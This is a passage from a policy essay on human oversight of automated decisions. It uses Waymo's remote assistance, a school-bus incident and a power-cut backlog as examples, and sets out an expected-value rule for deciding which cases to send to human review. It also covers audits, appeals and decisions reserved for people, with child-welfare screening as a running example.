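Waymo's record reflects the work of people as well as software, because the cars can request human help. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't watch the cars continuously, so they are not on the loop. A car sends them a question when its software is uncertain, and the software can use or reject their answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

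Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. None of the seven would disclose how often remote staff help, so outsiders can't tell how much the crash figures depend on that help.

Remote staff cannot help with split-second decisions. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way signal delays of up to about 300 milliseconds. A car going 35 miles per hour covers 15 feet in that time, before the remote worker has begun to react. The NTSB, the US transportation safety board, is investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour braked by itself but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 and directed the car to the curb only after the collision.

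Even when there is time to ask a person, the answer can make things worse. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles, apparently all with human drivers, also passed the bus. The board has not yet determined the cause. Markey's office asks whether the assistant saw an outdated picture, and points out that the companies had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

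Human review can cause delays when too many cars request it at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which created a backlog of requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the resulting delays contributed to congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving the cars information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively.

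Some robotaxis were also blocking others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if staff handle each car separately.

### A rule for choosing cases

An agency can estimate whether a review is worthwhile before asking for it. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong about a case, *L* the harm of a wrong decision, and *k* the cost of a review, including any harm from delay. As before, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. She prevents a harm of *L* with probability *pc* and causes one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, so

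net gain = *L*[*pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*] − *k*

Suppose that *c* = 0.6, *f* = 0.05, *L* = 10,000 and *k* = 50:

| Chance the AI is wrong | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm caused | Net gain after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 495 | −485 |
| 0.10 | 600 | 450 | +100 |
| 0.30 | 1,800 | 350 | +1,400 |

With these numbers, review is worthwhile only if the AI has more than about an 8.5 percent chance of being wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 have a 1 percent chance of error, 70 have a 10 percent chance and 30 have a 30 percent chance. The AI alone would make about 25 errors. If the reviewer checked only the 100 cases above that threshold, about 20 errors would remain. If she checked everything, there would be about 59, more than with no review at all, because she would introduce far more errors than she corrected.

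If the stakes rise and *L* becomes 1,000,000, the cost of the reviewer's time hardly matters, but the threshold falls only to 7.7 percent. Reviewing a case with a 1 percent chance of error then loses 43,550 instead of 485, because the errors she introduces are as serious as the ones she prevents. So, on grounds of accuracy, high stakes alone don't justify having this reviewer approve a decision.

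A more selective reviewer would change the result. When *L* is 10,000, she would be worth her cost on the 1 percent cases only if she changed no more than about one right answer in 1,000 to a wrong one. She might manage that if she overrode the system only when she knew a definite fact that it lacked, such as a child's move to an aunt's house.

The rule also assumes that *c* and *f* are the same for every case. Cases that are hard for the software may be hard for people too, as the school bus was for the assistant in Michigan. So an agency should measure its reviewers on the doubtful cases it plans to send them.

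### Errors that nobody flags

The main objection to this rule is that the system itself usually estimates *p*. A system that cannot detect a social circumstance will not flag the case as doubtful.

Suppose a grandmother who fed two children and took them to school every day died last week, and no record mentions her. Without this information, the software rates a report about the family as low risk. It also underestimates its chance of error, putting it at 1 percent because thousands of similar files turned out well. If the true chance is 40 percent, a review would bring a net gain of 2,050, but the rule, using the 1 percent estimate, predicts a loss of 485, so nobody opens the file.

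Asking the system again, or asking a second model, may repeat the mistake. Designers could have the software flag gaps they anticipate, such as a file that doesn't show who looks after the children during the day. A screener who has spoken to the caller could also flag a case herself, however confident the software is. Neither measure covers a circumstance that the designers didn't think of and the caller didn't mention.

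### Random audits and appeals

In a random audit, the agency samples decisions that nobody flagged, regardless of the system's confidence in them, and an auditor decides each case again without seeing the system's answer. If the auditor finds no errors in 300 decisions, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent.

That rate is an average and could hide a small group that the system regularly gets wrong. If one family in 200 has just lost a caregiver whom no record mentions, a sample of 300 has a 22 percent chance of including no such family. An auditor who reads only the file will also miss the grandmother, so some audits need a phone call or a visit, which intrudes on the family. Audits mainly help later families, because most of the people the system has already misjudged will not be in the sample.

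An appeal brings in someone who knows about the grandmother. It also directs review to cases where an error is more likely. Suppose 5 percent of a system's decisions are wrong, and 60 percent of the people affected by those errors appeal, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Then 24 percent of appeals concern wrong decisions. With the same reviewer as before, reviewing every decision would lose 225 per case, while reviewing only appeals would gain 1,010 per case.

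Appeals work only for people who know about a decision, object to it and can challenge it. A mother who works two jobs may miss the deadline. When the county closes a report about a neglected child, the child will almost never appeal, and the parents have no reason to. Audits should therefore focus on decisions that nobody is likely to contest, such as closed reports.

### Decisions always left to people

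A legislature could also draw up a fixed list of decisions that a person must make, whatever the estimate of *p*. Removing a child from home and sending someone to prison are obvious candidates. Some would support such a list because they believe people are owed a human decision. A list also offers some protection against overconfident software, and an agency that runs out of staff cannot shorten it.

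Reserving critical decisions for people leads to more wrong decisions if the machine is more accurate than they are. Those who write the list of reserved decisions should ask how many additional wrong decisions they would accept. They should leave off decisions that cannot wait for a person, such as when a car should brake.

For the decisions on the list, the person should hear the case and reach her own conclusion rather than approve a draft. Otherwise the list may protect very little. If software chose which records a judge saw and wrote the petition to remove a child, the judge would formally make the decision but might never learn the facts the software left out.

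### Combining the kinds of control

An agency can use these remedies while leaving most routine decisions to the software. In Allegheny County, for example, a person could decide only the doubtful reports, the appeals and everything on the reserved list.

On-the-loop control suits steps that take effect slowly and that someone can still cancel, such as a visit the software has booked for the next day. It also needs a safe default for when nobody responds. For example, several companies' driverless cars often pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. A report about a child has no equally safe default, because both a needless visit and a missed one can do harm.

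Managers over the loop would set the threshold for review, choose the audit sample, and look for patterns in the errors that audits and appeals uncover. If several families mentioned in their appeals that a relative had recently died, the managers could have the software include a question about caregivers in every case, which would help families who never appealed. Managers would also need the authority to suspend the system, as Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the power cut.

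It matters who decides when to take self-driving cars off the road. In December 2025, Waymo told the federal road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 cars for a software update, after some had passed stopped school buses. More incidents followed in January. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* reports that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, and that Waymo refused. A company loses fares whenever it stops its cars. A regulator could instead set a limit in advance, such as a number of illegal passes after which the cars must stay off the road during those hours.
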